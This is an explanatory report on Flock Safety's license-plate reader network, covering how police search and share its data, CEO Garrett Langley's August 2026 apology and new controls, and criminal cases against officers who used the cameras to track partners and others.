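# Flock Safety's August 2026 apology for police misuse of its license-plate cameras

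## What are Flock's cameras, and how do police search them?

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the largest network of automated license-plate readers (ALPRs) in the United States. These are roadside or vehicle-mounted cameras with software that makes searchable records of where and when plates pass. Police use the records to look for stolen cars, missing people and suspects. Some officers have also used them to follow wives, girlfriends and former partners. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* reported in August 2026 that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it, and that 46 of the cases involved Flock's system. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, apologized that month and announced new controls.

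Plate readers existed long before Flock. *Clocking Flock*, an August 2026 article in the trade magazine Security Management, dates them to the 1970s and cites an International Association of Chiefs of Police estimate that about 40 percent of American law enforcement agencies were using them in some form by 2022. Flock added a subscription that small towns could afford and software that lets one department search another's cameras.

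### The company and its customers

Langley, Matt Feury and Paige Todd founded Flock in 2017. Langley, an engineer, wanted to do something about a run of smash-and-grab break-ins in his Atlanta neighborhood, and his first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box. Homeowners' associations were the earliest customers. After four years they still made up more than 40% of the business, according to Gioino's (2026) Fortune profile, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*. Police contracts now dominate, but associations, apartment complexes, shopping centers and schools still sign up.

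Customers lease the cameras, typically for around $3,000 each per year. Monroe, Washington's contract, for example, charges $66,000 a year for 22 cameras, plus about $7,800 in installation fees in the first year. It renews automatically unless one side gives notice. The cameras run on solar panels and send their data over cellular networks, so installers can put them up almost anywhere. Motorola and Axon sell similar systems, and both had established relationships with police before Flock entered the market.

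Investors valued Flock at $8.3 billion in its most recent funding round, and its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. More than half of its new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, including video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones and search software. But on December 2 the company announced that it was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing more slowly than it had expected, and that its drone business would become an independent brand, as ABC News reported in *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

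Most figures for the size of the network come from Flock. In August 2026 it told the Post that it had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, 140,000 active users and 20 billion plate reads a month. A plate read is a record of one vehicle passing one camera, so the average camera makes about 5,500 a day. Flock also gave the 120,000 figure to Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, gives a similar count. Its article *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) puts the number in service in late September at 123,638, based on a researcher's dataset.

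The number of police customers is less certain. Security Management gives the commonly used figure of 7,000, out of more than 17,000 agencies in the country. But in July, Flock Safety's *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (2026) gave 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses. In October 2025, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used 7,000 for the "agencies and organizations" with access to the network, so the higher figure may include some customers that are not police.

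### From the camera to an alert

Flock's cameras photograph every vehicle that passes, whether or not the driver has done anything wrong. Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network* contrasts them with red-light cameras, which take a picture when someone commits a violation.

Flock's machine-learning models then read the plate. Flock trains them on the plate designs of all 50 states, including those with stacked or undersized characters, and retrains them weekly as designs change. The models identify both the plate number and the issuing state, since two states can issue the same number. Each read also gets a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. Langley (2026) wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the system labels low-confidence reads and never sends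 them to officers as alerts.

Accounts differ on how good the pictures are. The Post describes Flock's main model, the Falcon, as able to read the plate of a speeding car at night or in heavy rain. Jon Polly, a security consultant interviewed by Security Management, says Flock relies on something closer to an ordinary surveillance camera, which needs decent light and weather and is better suited to slow traffic at a neighborhood entrance than to an interstate.

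The software also notes what the car looks like. According to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*, a complete record holds the following:

- an image of the plate and an image of the vehicle
- the plate number and the issuing state
- characteristics of the vehicle, such as make and color
- the date, the time and the location of the camera

A plate read does not include the driver's name, address or date of birth, and Flock's plate readers do not use facial recognition, as Lieberman (2026) explains in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, an article on Flock's site. This limits what someone can learn from a stranger's plate read alone, but it does little to limit an officer who already knows whose car it is.

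The camera keeps the record briefly and then sends it to cloud storage. The system immediately checks the plate against hot lists, which are lists of wanted plates, and issues an alert if it finds a match. The most widely used hot list comes from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's shared database of crime records. Its entries fall under topics such as "Stolen Vehicle," "Missing Person" and "Gang or Suspected Terrorist," according to *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Alerts for abducted children and missing elderly people reach the system in a similar way.

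Customers can also add their own hot lists. A police department might enter a burglary suspect's plate and attach case notes so that whoever receives the alert knows why the car matters. Private customers can add lists too, including for purposes other than finding wanted criminals. One Flock Safety brochure includes "Suspended Student Entered Campus" among its sample alerts.

If the plate and issuing state match an entry and the confidence score is high enough, the system sends an alert with the car's location to the officers who receive that list. Flock tells officers to treat the alert as a lead and check the plate by eye before they act, because misreads and out-of-date entries have led to wrongful stops.

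### Searching the stored reads

Our supermarket driver isn't on a hot list, so nobody gets an alert. The record stays in the database anyway, and an officer can search for it later to see where the car has been, whereas a hot list only alerts police to new sightings.

In the simplest search, an officer logs in, types a plate number, gives a reason and gets back the matching reads, which the software can show on a map. For the reason, Flock provides a drop-down menu and a text field where the officer can enter a case number. Officers generally do not need a warrant for these searches, though whether the Constitution requires one is in dispute.

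An officer who has no plate number can search by a vehicle's appearance, a feature Flock sells as "Vehicle Fingerprint." According to a Flock Safety product sheet, officers can filter by make, body type, color, state of registration, decals, bumper stickers and racks. They can also search for partial and temporary plates. Newer software accepts descriptions in ordinary language, so an officer can ask for a white minivan with bumper stickers.

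The search for the Brown University gunman shows how police can use Flock's cameras to identify a car from its description. On December 13, 2025, a man killed two people on the campus in Providence, Rhode Island, and wounded eight. Investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Providence police searched for that description across a network of more than 70 Flock cameras, covering the previous 30 days, and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. Investigators got the plate number from the images, traced the car to a rental company, and within a week had tracked the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire. Gioino, who recounts this case, compares it with that of a Florida officer whom police arrested in August 2026 over more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car. The officer would not have needed to search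 by appearance, because he could type in her plate number.

Each agency decides which of its officers get log-ins. The agency administrator manages the department's Flock accounts and settings and reviews any searches that the software flags. Since the start of August 2026, everyone has needed a second proof of identity besides a password to log in. Some Flock staff can also access the data for customer support and repairs.

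### Sharing between agencies

Much of Flock's value to police, and much of the worry about it, comes from agencies sharing their license-plate records. A town with ten cameras would learn little from its own records once a car had left town.

Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by Langley, lists an agency's options for sharing its data. The agency can keep the data to itself, or share it with other departments one at a time, with every agency inside a chosen radius (such as 10 miles), or with agencies across its state. It can also join National Lookup, which covers the cameras of every participating department in the country. According to the statement, National Lookup accepts only a complete plate number, so an officer can't use it to search for every gray Nissan in America. Gioino, however, describes officers searching by description across thousands of jurisdictions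 at once. The two accounts may both be right, since a department with enough direct sharing partners could search widely without National Lookup.

Under Flock's National Lookup option, a department that opens its cameras to searches by the rest of the network can search theirs in return. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its police customers had enrolled, according to Stanley (2025) in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*. California law forbids sharing the data across state borders, and Flock has switched National Lookup off for agencies there. In its notice to those agencies, Flock acknowledged that some communities' data had gone out of state before the change.

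Records requests give some idea of how much police share and search this data. The Atlanta police share data with nearly 2,000 other departments, according to *Atlanta surveillance is more vast than you think* (2026), an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution based on documents that the ACLU of Georgia obtained. In Virginia, Stanley notes, local reporters found that thousands of outside agencies had searched drivers' histories more than 7 million times in twelve months.

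Flock says that sharing is off until a customer turns it on, but Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management about a chief who didn't know his own department had joined the nationwide lookup. Atstupenas also points out that the weakest policy in a wide network governs all the data in it. A city can have strict rules for its own officers and still let its camera data be searched by an officer in another state whose department has hardly any rules.

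Private customers can search much less than police can. A homeowners' association can search its own cameras and can choose to share them with the local police. Flock Safety says in a handout that private customers never get access to police data or to the statewide and national lookups.

### Who owns the data

Flock usually says that customers own their data and decide who may see it, how long to keep it and whether to share it. That seems a fair description of the software's settings, but the contracts are more complicated.

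In an October 2025 article, Stanley pointed to a clause in Flock's default agreement that licensed the company to disclose a police department's data "for investigative purposes," even if the department had restricted access to its own officers. Boston's police had negotiated the clause out of their agreement. Stanley later criticized Flock's February 2026 terms, which left formal ownership of the data with the customer but gave Flock a perpetual right to use it to support and improve its services. Flock replied in *Flock provides terms & conditions update* that this provision is standard in the software industry and permits neither a transfer of ownership nor a sale. According to its plate-reader policy, the company uses under one percent of images for machine learning and first removes identifying information from them.

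Flock revised its standard terms again on August 21, 2026. Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, wrote in *Building on Trust* that the terms now rule out any sale of customer data and treat unauthorized sharing as a breach of contract. Flock also gave up a power to disclose confidential customer data at a government agency's request when someone was in imminent danger. These changes don't alter contracts that customers had negotiated separately, which can differ considerably from the standard terms. Gioino reports that the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found one agreement under which Flock would keep data for five years, and one that let it use material for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion." What Flock may do with a city's plate reads therefore depends on which contract the city signed.

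### Retention periods and audit logs

Flock stores plate reads for a set retention period before deleting them, which limits how far back an officer can search. The default was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when the company cut it to seven. Existing customers keep their current period, and any customer can choose a different one within the law. New Hampshire law requires deletion within minutes. With a seven-day period, the Providence police could not have looked back over the first days of December.

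Flock's system records searches in an audit log. Each entry contains the username, the date and time, the stated purpose, and the plate or other details that the officer entered. Flock keeps these entries permanently, long after the plate reads that the search returned are gone.

A copy of the entry goes to the officer's own agency and to every agency whose cameras the search covered. If an officer in Kansas runs a plate through National Lookup, the search appears in the logs of participating departments across the country, where their administrators can look it up. More than 1,500 agencies also publish a "transparency portal," a web page with their retention period, sharing partners and search activity.

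The log records the reason the officer typed, which may not be the real one. The agency is responsible for checking it against an actual case. Flock's November 2025 policy encouraged customers to adopt rules for using the system and schedule regular audits, but left both up to them.

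## What did Flock's chief executive admit, and what did he not admit?

In August 2026 Langley admitted that police officers had abused Flock's system and that the company could have done more, earlier, to stop them. He also said Flock had been wrong to let departments choose whether officers must enter a case code, which ties a search to a specific police case. He did not accept that Flock had caused the abuse, and he did not concede that month that a network recording every passing driver is harmful in itself, though some headlines overstated what he had said.

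### Before the apology

Langley used to argue that elected officials should set the rules for the cameras. "No one elected me president," he told CNN in December 2025, in an interview that Egypt Independent republished. When 9News, a Denver television station, asked him about controlling how police used his company's product, he said he didn't think that was his job, Notebookcheck reported.

Flock was already making some of the rules for how police use its cameras. It picked the 30-day default for keeping plate reads and made case codes optional. There is still a case against Flock writing these rules, since plenty of people would object to a private company doing that for their police.

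Langley showed less deference to the public when people campaigned against the cameras. In a 2025 interview with Forbes, he called DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps plate readers, a "terroristic organization." The Daily Wire's *The Spectacular PR Collapse Of Flock Safety*, a hostile commentary, says Flock also sent cease-and-desist letters and told police clients that the mappers were fringe radicals who wanted to defund the police. That December, Langley emailed police clients and blamed activists for cities' decisions to drop Flock. He named Charlottesville, Virginia, as one of those cities. Its police chief, Michael Kochis, called the email inappropriate and "pouting," according to Cville Right Now's *Flock CEO includes Charlottesville, Staunton in email blaming activists*. An article on the ACLU of Maine site called the email a sign that Flock didn't credit its critics with "good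 faith or rational desires."

Langley apologized for the DeFlock remark in July 2026 and called it a "mistake," according to Lauren Feiner's *Flock CEO: 'We got this one wrong'* (The Verge, 2026). So his tone had begun to soften before the Post's investigation appeared.

Langley had also already conceded that officers were abusing the system. On July 30 the car website The Drive published Joel Feder's interview with him, *Flock's CEO Admits Police Abuse 'Is a Problem.' Then Defends His Company* (Feder, 2026). Police had surrounded Feder and his wife after Flock's cameras matched their car to a faulty entry in the FBI's database. Langley told Feder, "The abuse is a problem" and "Any level of abuse is unacceptable." He added that the technology had solved over a million cases in the previous year and that the level of abuse was "incredibly low relative to that."

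This comparison makes Flock look better than it should. The million is the company's own figure, and two weeks later the company made a weaker claim to the Post, that the cameras had helped officers *investigate* a million crimes a year. The number of known abuses includes only the officers who have been caught.

### From the investigation to the announcement

The Washington Post published its investigation on Sunday, August 2. Tech Brew's *Flock's CEO admits to an abuse problem* covered it the next day, alongside the interview in The Drive. Langley also spoke to the Post, saying that misuse was inevitable and that Flock concentrated on giving departments tools to catch culprits afterwards. "We're not going to change humans, and humans make bad decisions," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue Police Officers Have Turned Flock's Nationwide Camera Network Into a Stalking Tool*.

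Eleven days later, Flock said its newly mandatory audit tool would intervene early "rather than simply documenting misuse after the fact," according to a statement quoted in Duffy's CNN article, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. "Documenting misuse after the fact" fairly describes what Langley had defended on August 2.

In between, The Post confirmed more than a dozen additional cases of plate-reader misuse, and Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees, four of them officers, over accusations that they had searched for friends and family and let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. Langley says he previewed the changes to 100 police chiefs in the week before the announcement, and that all of them supported the plan.

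Flock announced the changes on Thursday, August 13. It would shorten the default retention period and require police customers to use case codes and Audit Assistance, its software for flagging abnormal searches. Langley accompanied the announcement with interviews with Semafor, CNN, CBS News, The Verge, Bloomberg and the Post. Semafor published its article at 9 a.m. Eastern time, and CNN broadcast its *Interview With Flock Founder and CEO Garrett Langley* (2026) in the half hour that began at 10:30.

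In a post on Flock's website, which Security Management quotes, he called the changes a "continuation of our commitment to both safety and privacy," but in the interviews he talked much more about having changed his mind.

On August 26, after the announcement, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation and demanded that Langley explain how Flock protects Americans' data, according to his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026).

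### The exact words

Langley came closest to a general apology when he said, "I'm sorry that the system has failed you." *Flock Safety CEO apologizes for license plate reader misuse, announces policy changes* (Tarpley, 2026), a story for WECT, a television station in Wilmington, North Carolina, quotes this sentence. *Flock Admits Failures That Put Innocent People at Risk* (Feder, 2026) attributes almost the same sentence to the CNN interview on the morning of August 13, so WECT may not have had it first, and Langley may have used it more than once.

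"The system" in this sentence could mean Flock's software, or it could mean the departments, supervisors and lawmakers who should have kept officers in check. If Langley meant the latter, he was apologizing largely for other people's failures.

His apology to CBS was more personal. That morning he had listened to an interview with one of the women in the stalking cases. "I apologize," he said. "It kills me that she went through that." He expressed regret for what happened to her but did not say what Flock did wrong. He was more direct when the interviewer asked whether he had taken responsibility soon enough, calling hindsight "a brutal tool" and saying "of course, we could have done more earlier." CBS News published the story as *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused* (2026), and Charles (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Flock Safety CEO Forced to Apologize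 After Report Exposes Cops Stalking Women*.

When Langley told The Verge, "We got this one wrong," he was talking only about the tool that lets a department's administrator require case codes. He called it "such an obvious way to curb abuse" and said Flock should have made it a requirement. He told the BBC much the same thing, in a remark Feder quotes. The ACLU and the EFF had argued that police should need an active case number to search Flock's data, and Langley now said, "They're right."

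In a fourth statement that week, Langley denied that Flock is "Big Brother." TechRadar's *Flock CEO says 'we're not Big Brother'* traces the remark to a Bloomberg interview in which he said the cameras exist to improve public safety and reduce crime. *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that he also complained to Semafor about the "misconception that we are some evil entity." Both remarks defend Flock's motives, but many of its critics worry more about what police can do with the network, whatever the company intended.

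### How much blame did he accept for Flock?

Langley's clearest concession about his own company concerned timing. The case-code requirement and Audit Assistance were both optional before August. "I had this hope," he told the Post, that state and local lawmakers would look at these controls and force departments to use them. "And they haven't." The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* also reports him saying that company executives had held off because they expected more local officials to turn the controls on themselves.

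The dates make this a weak excuse. Flock first let agencies require a case number in July 2025, and it released Audit Assistance in April 2026. Waiting for lawmakers could explain a delay of thirteen months in the first case and four in the second, but not the years from 2017 to 2025, when departments had no way to make Flock's software require a case number. Lawmakers also can't easily mandate a control that the vendor hasn't built.

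Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, said that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches," because officers had already misused other police databases. His comments appear in MPR News' *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* (2026). The Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against plate-reader surveillance, traces reports of abuse of Flock and similar systems back to 2021.

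Langley only implied that Flock's design made abuse easier. If requiring a case code is an obvious way to curb abuse, then software that let officers search without one made abuse easier than it needed to be. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University's law school was more direct, telling the Post, "There is no reason the system shouldn't have been designed that way." Langley had also conceded to Feder in July that Flock once did not require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at log-in. Without it, investigators have more trouble establishing who actually ran a search.

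Langley rejected the idea that Flock is the source of the problem, telling CBS, "I don't think that Flock created police abuse." McGraw Hill's *Flock CEO Apologizes for Cases Where Surveillance Technology Abused* (2026), a teaching note for business-law courses, broadly agrees. It says that more of the fault lies with law enforcement and that the technology serves the public good when police use it properly.

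But the statement is true mainly because it sets the bar so high. Officers did look up partners and neighbors before Flock existed, but a database of criminal records can't show an officer where his ex-girlfriend drove last week. Langley was talking about the officers' conduct, while *Too Little, Too Late*, a commentary on the August changes, objects to what Flock had made available to them. It says Flock's audit tools address a problem "that Flock itself has created," namely a system that tracks all cars all the time and is open to abuse.

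The chief executive admitted even less about wrongful stops. Flock's announcement referred to Feder's case and repeated that an alert is only a lead, which leaves the officer to check it. Feder accused the company of "skirting responsibility."

Langley did not concede that the network itself does harm, which is the admission that matters most to some critics. Robert Frommer, a senior attorney at the Institute for Justice, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search. Frommer thinks judges should decide by issuing warrants, and a case code does not address that objection.

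Langley came closest to admitting that the cameras reduce privacy when he called for compromise, in remarks reported on August 27. He said that people who talk only about privacy or only about safety have the wrong priority, and that "what we have to prioritize as a country is compromise." Malwarebytes replied in *Flock wants privacy to meet surveillance halfway* (2026) that the public had already been doing the compromising. That reply is reasonable, because drivers cannot opt out of cameras on public roads.

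### Did Flock expose the abuse itself?

Alongside the apologies, Langley claimed credit for exposing the abuse. "It's not that people abuse Flock," he told The Washington Post on August 13. "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power." He told CBS that Flock was the first company ever to "shine a light" on police abuse and build tools to find it. Two weeks earlier he had made a slightly weaker claim, telling Feder that Flock was "one of the only systems" with auditing and detection of abnormal behavior. But in the same interview he said that "all these cases" had come to light because Flock's system flagged them.

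Good evidence supports part of this. The audit log gives investigators a record of what an officer did. Savannah's police department said it learned of the misuse there through Flock's voluntary audit function. Flock has announced that some officers were charged after Audit Assistance reports, and says agencies that turned the tool on identified more abuse.

The word "all" is much harder to defend. Flock released Audit Assistance in April 2026, years after the first reports of abuse, and by August only about a third of its police customers had switched it on. Adams's point about older databases also counts against the claim to have been first, since people knew about searches for personal reasons in those systems before Flock existed.

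Someone also has to read the log and recognize the misuse it records. Marci Bakely is an Air Force veteran in Georgia whose former boyfriend, a police chief, searched for her plate hundreds of times. Authorities charged him with stalking and with misusing a plate reader. Flock's log should contain an entry for each search, which makes it useful evidence, but the logging evidently didn't deter him from searching hundreds of times.

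Langley nonetheless warned officers, "You will get caught, plain and simple," in an interview that McGraw Hill quotes. He asked states to make such searches a crime as well as a firing offense. He also told The Verge that the public would see more firings and arrests as more departments used Audit Assistance. More firings and arrests would show that the tool catches some officers, but not how many it misses.

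### Why did his tone change?

Langley told CNN that over two years of conversations, people kept saying they didn't trust the police, and he came to think that Flock had "a responsibility, maybe an obligation even," to set the standard. He told Semafor that communities had "a higher expectation of Flock than maybe even I was holding us to." He told The Verge that all he wanted from skeptics was "a fair shot."

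He also said it took him "maybe longer than it should have" to grasp the company's impact. He illustrated that impact with July's results: almost a thousand missing people and more than 22,000 stolen cars found. Greenhalgh (2026), in the blog post *Flock CEO*, called this "such a CEO way to apologize for something." The criticism is understandable, because the chief executive went from admitting a fault to promoting the company within a few sentences.

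Critics credit the backlash for the changes instead. By August 13, DeFlock's tracker listed more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had canceled, suspended or rejected a contract or deactivated their cameras since the start of the year. Duffy noted that some cities that dropped Flock had signed with its competitor Axon. Frommer described a company in "panic mode," and ACLU (2026) attributed the changes to "a torrent of criticism." The Washington Examiner's *Flock safety called its critics 'terrorists'* (2026) treated the new privacy message as a response to months of backlash. The Daily Wire argued that Langley had tried every standard crisis-communications tactic and failed because Flock had "a legitimacy problem" that no message could fix.

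Bakely hoped the changes would curb abuse but worried that they were mostly a "temporary Band-Aid" to shield the company. "They knew before that stuff like this would happen," she told the Post.

The timing supports the critics. On August 2 Langley was still calling misuse inevitable, and by August 13 he was imposing controls that Flock had left optional for months. The July apology to DeFlock suggests that he was already rethinking his approach, but cities had begun leaving by then. His account and the critics' are also hard to separate, because the residents he describes listening to at council meetings included people who were asking their councils to cancel. The Verge pointed out that he also had a commercial reason to want new laws, since they would force Flock's competitors to adopt the same guardrails.

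### "We would fire them"

*Flock's CEO Says It Has Never Dropped A Police Customer* (Rivers, 2026) reported on October 15 that Flock had never ended a police contract over misuse of its cameras, though Langley insisted that it would. "If a customer knowingly broke the law, we would fire them," he said. He was speaking at the technology conference TechCrunch Disrupt while protesters rallied outside, according to *Flock's CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse* (Constantin, 2026). *Flock CEO defends surveillance expansion as privacy concerns intensify* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that he continued to defend the network's growth, arguing that surveillance can improve public safety.

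The condition is narrow because Flock's customer is the police department. An officer who secretly tracks his wife wouldn't meet it unless the department knew. The condition is awkward to apply when the accused officer runs the department. The Post found that in some towns the police chief is also the agency administrator, and that some chiefs had lost their jobs or faced criminal charges over Flock misuse. Flock kept those departments as customers too.

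Flock may have had decent reasons, since cutting off a town's new chief would do little for the people the old chief tracked. Still, the October answer is hard to reconcile with what Langley told Duffy in August, that "Police might pay the bills," but "our customer is the community."

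## How did officers use the network to follow people they knew?

Most of the officers in these cases typed in the plate of a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner or that person's new partner to see where the car had been. Some did this a handful of times, others thousands. Several revealed their searches by telling the women what they had seen.

The totals are large partly because a search returns only past plate reads. An officer who wants to know where a car is today has to keep searching, unless he puts the plate on a hot list. The Washington Post reported that a sheriff's deputy in Florida allegedly put a young actress on a watch list in a rival system called Guardian, then nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. Authorities arrested him in March 2026.

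### The police chief in Braselton, Georgia

Michael Steffman was the police chief of Braselton, a small town in the Atlanta suburbs. Marci Bakely met him on Tinder in 2022. She says he became controlling within months, going through 13 years of her Facebook history, forcing her to block men who had left comments, and demanding access to her doorbell camera. They broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting her. He seemed to know when she had gone to the grocery store, to the doctor or on a date, and sometimes texted within minutes, though he worked 15 miles from her home.

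Looking for an explanation, Bakely put up three cameras, waved a hidden-camera detector over the walls of her house, and asked a mechanic three times to check her Kia for trackers. These checks could not have revealed a license-plate camera on a pole beside the road to the supermarket.

In July 2024 she pressed Steffman for an answer, and he admitted using a "Flock camera." She didn't recognize the name. He explained that it read license plates, called it a lapse in judgment and said he wouldn't look again. "Don't worry I'm not tracking you," he wrote. She believed he had looked her up only once.

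Months later she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs released under public-records laws and lets people look up a plate. According to the site, Steffman had searched for her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times. He searched for Bakely's car for about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times a week and often between midnight and 4 a.m. The searches stopped in August 2025, so they began around July 2024, and he seems to have made most of them after promising to stop.

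That August, Bakely asked a court for a restraining order and wrote that Steffman was using the cameras to track her location. The judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but denied the order because she had no evidence to "support current allegations of stalking." Logs that later became public show that he had been searching for her until that month. The judge suggested that she complain to the local sheriff's office, which referred the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation.

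State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of a license-plate reader. He had resigned shortly before, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Five days before the bureau announced the arrest, the town posted a photograph of him with the mayor and council to celebrate his 20 years of "dedicated service." He died at home in April 2026, in what officials said was a suicide, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

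### Officers whom courts have convicted

Zachary Klein, an 11-year veteran of the police department in Lufkin, Texas, used the network to follow his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and other men she had dated. When he was indicted in August 2026, he was accused of searching for them more than 10,000 times. *One of Nation's Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026), a USA Today article that Money Talks News republished in October, reports a higher figure of 25,000 unauthorized searches. That would average about 34 a day over the two years that state investigators described. Klein pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts of misuse of official information and was sentenced on September 30 to five years in prison. The district attorney said his misconduct had also jeopardized an open manslaughter case.

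Alexander Vanny, a former sheriff's deputy in Riverside County, California, received a longer sentence of six years, but plate searches were only part of his case. A jury convicted him in December 2025 on 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data. Prosecutors described a months-long campaign against his former fiancée that included following her around town and hiding a camera in her roommate's bathroom. The car he looked up may have belonged to someone else. His attorney says the case focused on Vanny photographing the plate of a man who had driven her away from a bar, and that he did so out of concern for her. The Institute for Justice says he tracked one of her friends.

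In Kechi, Kansas, police lieutenant Victor Heiar used Flock to follow his estranged wife. One morning she drove their children to her father's house for breakfast and began getting texts demanding to know where she had taken them. Heiar later described the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday and the children's day care, which she had kept secret from him out of fear. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and got 18 months' probation. The department fired him, and the state revoked his police certification. Neither The Post nor the institute gives a search count for Heiar or Vanny.

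Cristian Morales, a police officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, searched the network while off duty and labeled the searches "welfare" checks. In March, The Marshall Project (2026) put the number of searches at five. By August it was seven, according to *Menasha officer sentenced for abusing Flock as statewide reckoning continues* (Holmes, 2026), and the searches drew on between 15,234 and 92,702 cameras across the country. An investigator's affidavit alleged that Morales wanted to know whether his girlfriend had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy. It said he texted her that he had verified she hadn't gone, told her "You continue to lie," and later contacted the clinic to try to get her medical records.

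Police arrested Morales on suspicion of stalking, but he pleaded no contest to one count of misconduct in office. The prosecution and the defense had agreed on three months in jail. The judge, who called him an "oathbreaker," instead gave him six months on August 17, along with three years' probation and a $250 fine, and barred him from police work and from using Flock (WTAQ, *Judge rejects plea deal, gives ex-Menasha officer 6 months for tracking ex*, 2026). Two days later, the judge refused to release him while he appealed the sentence (Charniak, *Former officer denied bid to stay out of jail during appeal*, 2026).

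Morales's lawyer had complained that another officer used Flock more often and got a lighter sentence. The complaint is plausible. Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee officer, was accused of searching for a woman he was dating and her ex-partner nearly 180 times in two months, giving "investigation" as his reason. *Flock search misuse* (Mandella, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to attempted misconduct, a misdemeanor, and got a fine and 12 months' probation in July. Both men worked in Wisconsin, so differences between state laws can't explain the gap in their sentences. Prosecutors charged Morales with a felony and Ayala with a misdemeanor.

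Coty Hall, an officer in Niceville, Florida, ran 192 improper searches, including some to track a former partner who was also an officer. He pleaded no contest to computer misuse, stalking and battery, and received probation.

### Pending cases, and cases without charges

James Heneghan, a sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 felony charges. He is accused of making over 6,000 illegal searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew.

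In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged five officers on September 23, 2026. The charges include fraud and official misconduct (Cassel, *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras*, 2026). Four of the officers were still on the force and one had left (News Now Warsaw, *Five Indianapolis officers face misconduct charges over use of Flock cameras*, 2026).

The most detailed allegations concern Jonathan Schultz, an 18-year veteran. ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026) describes court records alleging that he used the city's 300 Flock cameras to find women and then approach them. He had met one at a workout class and another at her workplace. The second woman told him it was "creepy" that he had got her phone number. He allegedly searched for a third woman's plate more than 170 times in three months and left a note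 on her car.

The other four cases are also about relationships, at least in part. According to the Institute for Justice, the charges are that:

- Matthew Binford searched for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times under another officer's log-in
- Michael Rogers monitored his wife and a firefighter he suspected of having an affair with her
- Cassandra Crawley tracked fellow officers, one of whom she had dated
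- Abigail Cramer, who has resigned, tracked her wife's ex-wife

If the allegation against Binford is true, the audit log recorded the wrong person's name for those searches.

The institute's database lists Heneghan and the Indianapolis five as facing charges and gives no outcome for any of them. But it also omits the convictions of Klein and Morales, so courts may have since decided some of the six cases. This report therefore treats the claims against all six as allegations.

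Two other pending cases show that the reason an officer enters for a search can reveal little about its purpose. Skylar Thompson, a former deputy in Jackson County, Indiana, allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times and gave city planning as the reason, according to WRGA's *Ex-Indiana deputy charged with felony for allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). Frank McGrath, a former deputy in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, entered "suspicious" as his reason. He first tried to mislead the lieutenant who asked about his searches, then admitted making them. Prosecutors charged him with two felonies in August.

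Some officers are never charged. George Oppedyk, the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was checking "the system's reliability." The state attorney general concluded he couldn't prove a crime, and Oppedyk left office in April 2026, more than two years early. In Pasadena, Texas, an officer avoided prosecution by giving up his police license, according to ABC13's *Former Pasadena officer avoids prosecution by surrendering license* (2026).

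### Stalking, curiosity, favors and officers' own cars

The Institute for Justice counts a case as stalking if an officer used a plate reader to track a current, former or hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a family member. This definition is broader than the crime of stalking. It includes Morales's case, for example, but his conviction is for misconduct in office.

Some officers looked people up out of curiosity, without any sustained effort to follow them. An officer in Columbus, Ohio, used Flock to investigate a driver he had been in a crash with. One in Springville, Alabama, looked up a relative's vehicle and resigned after an audit found the search. The police chief in Moody, Alabama, said "There was no victim in this case" when he fired an officer for misusing Flock.

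Outsiders often can't tell whether a search was idle or menacing, because departments don't say whose car it was. Deer Park, Texas, suspended an officer for 10 days for allegedly searching for one plate 165 times over several months without a police purpose. That sounds like more than curiosity, but the institute files the case under "non-law-enforcement use," which covers both personal and unspecified misuse.

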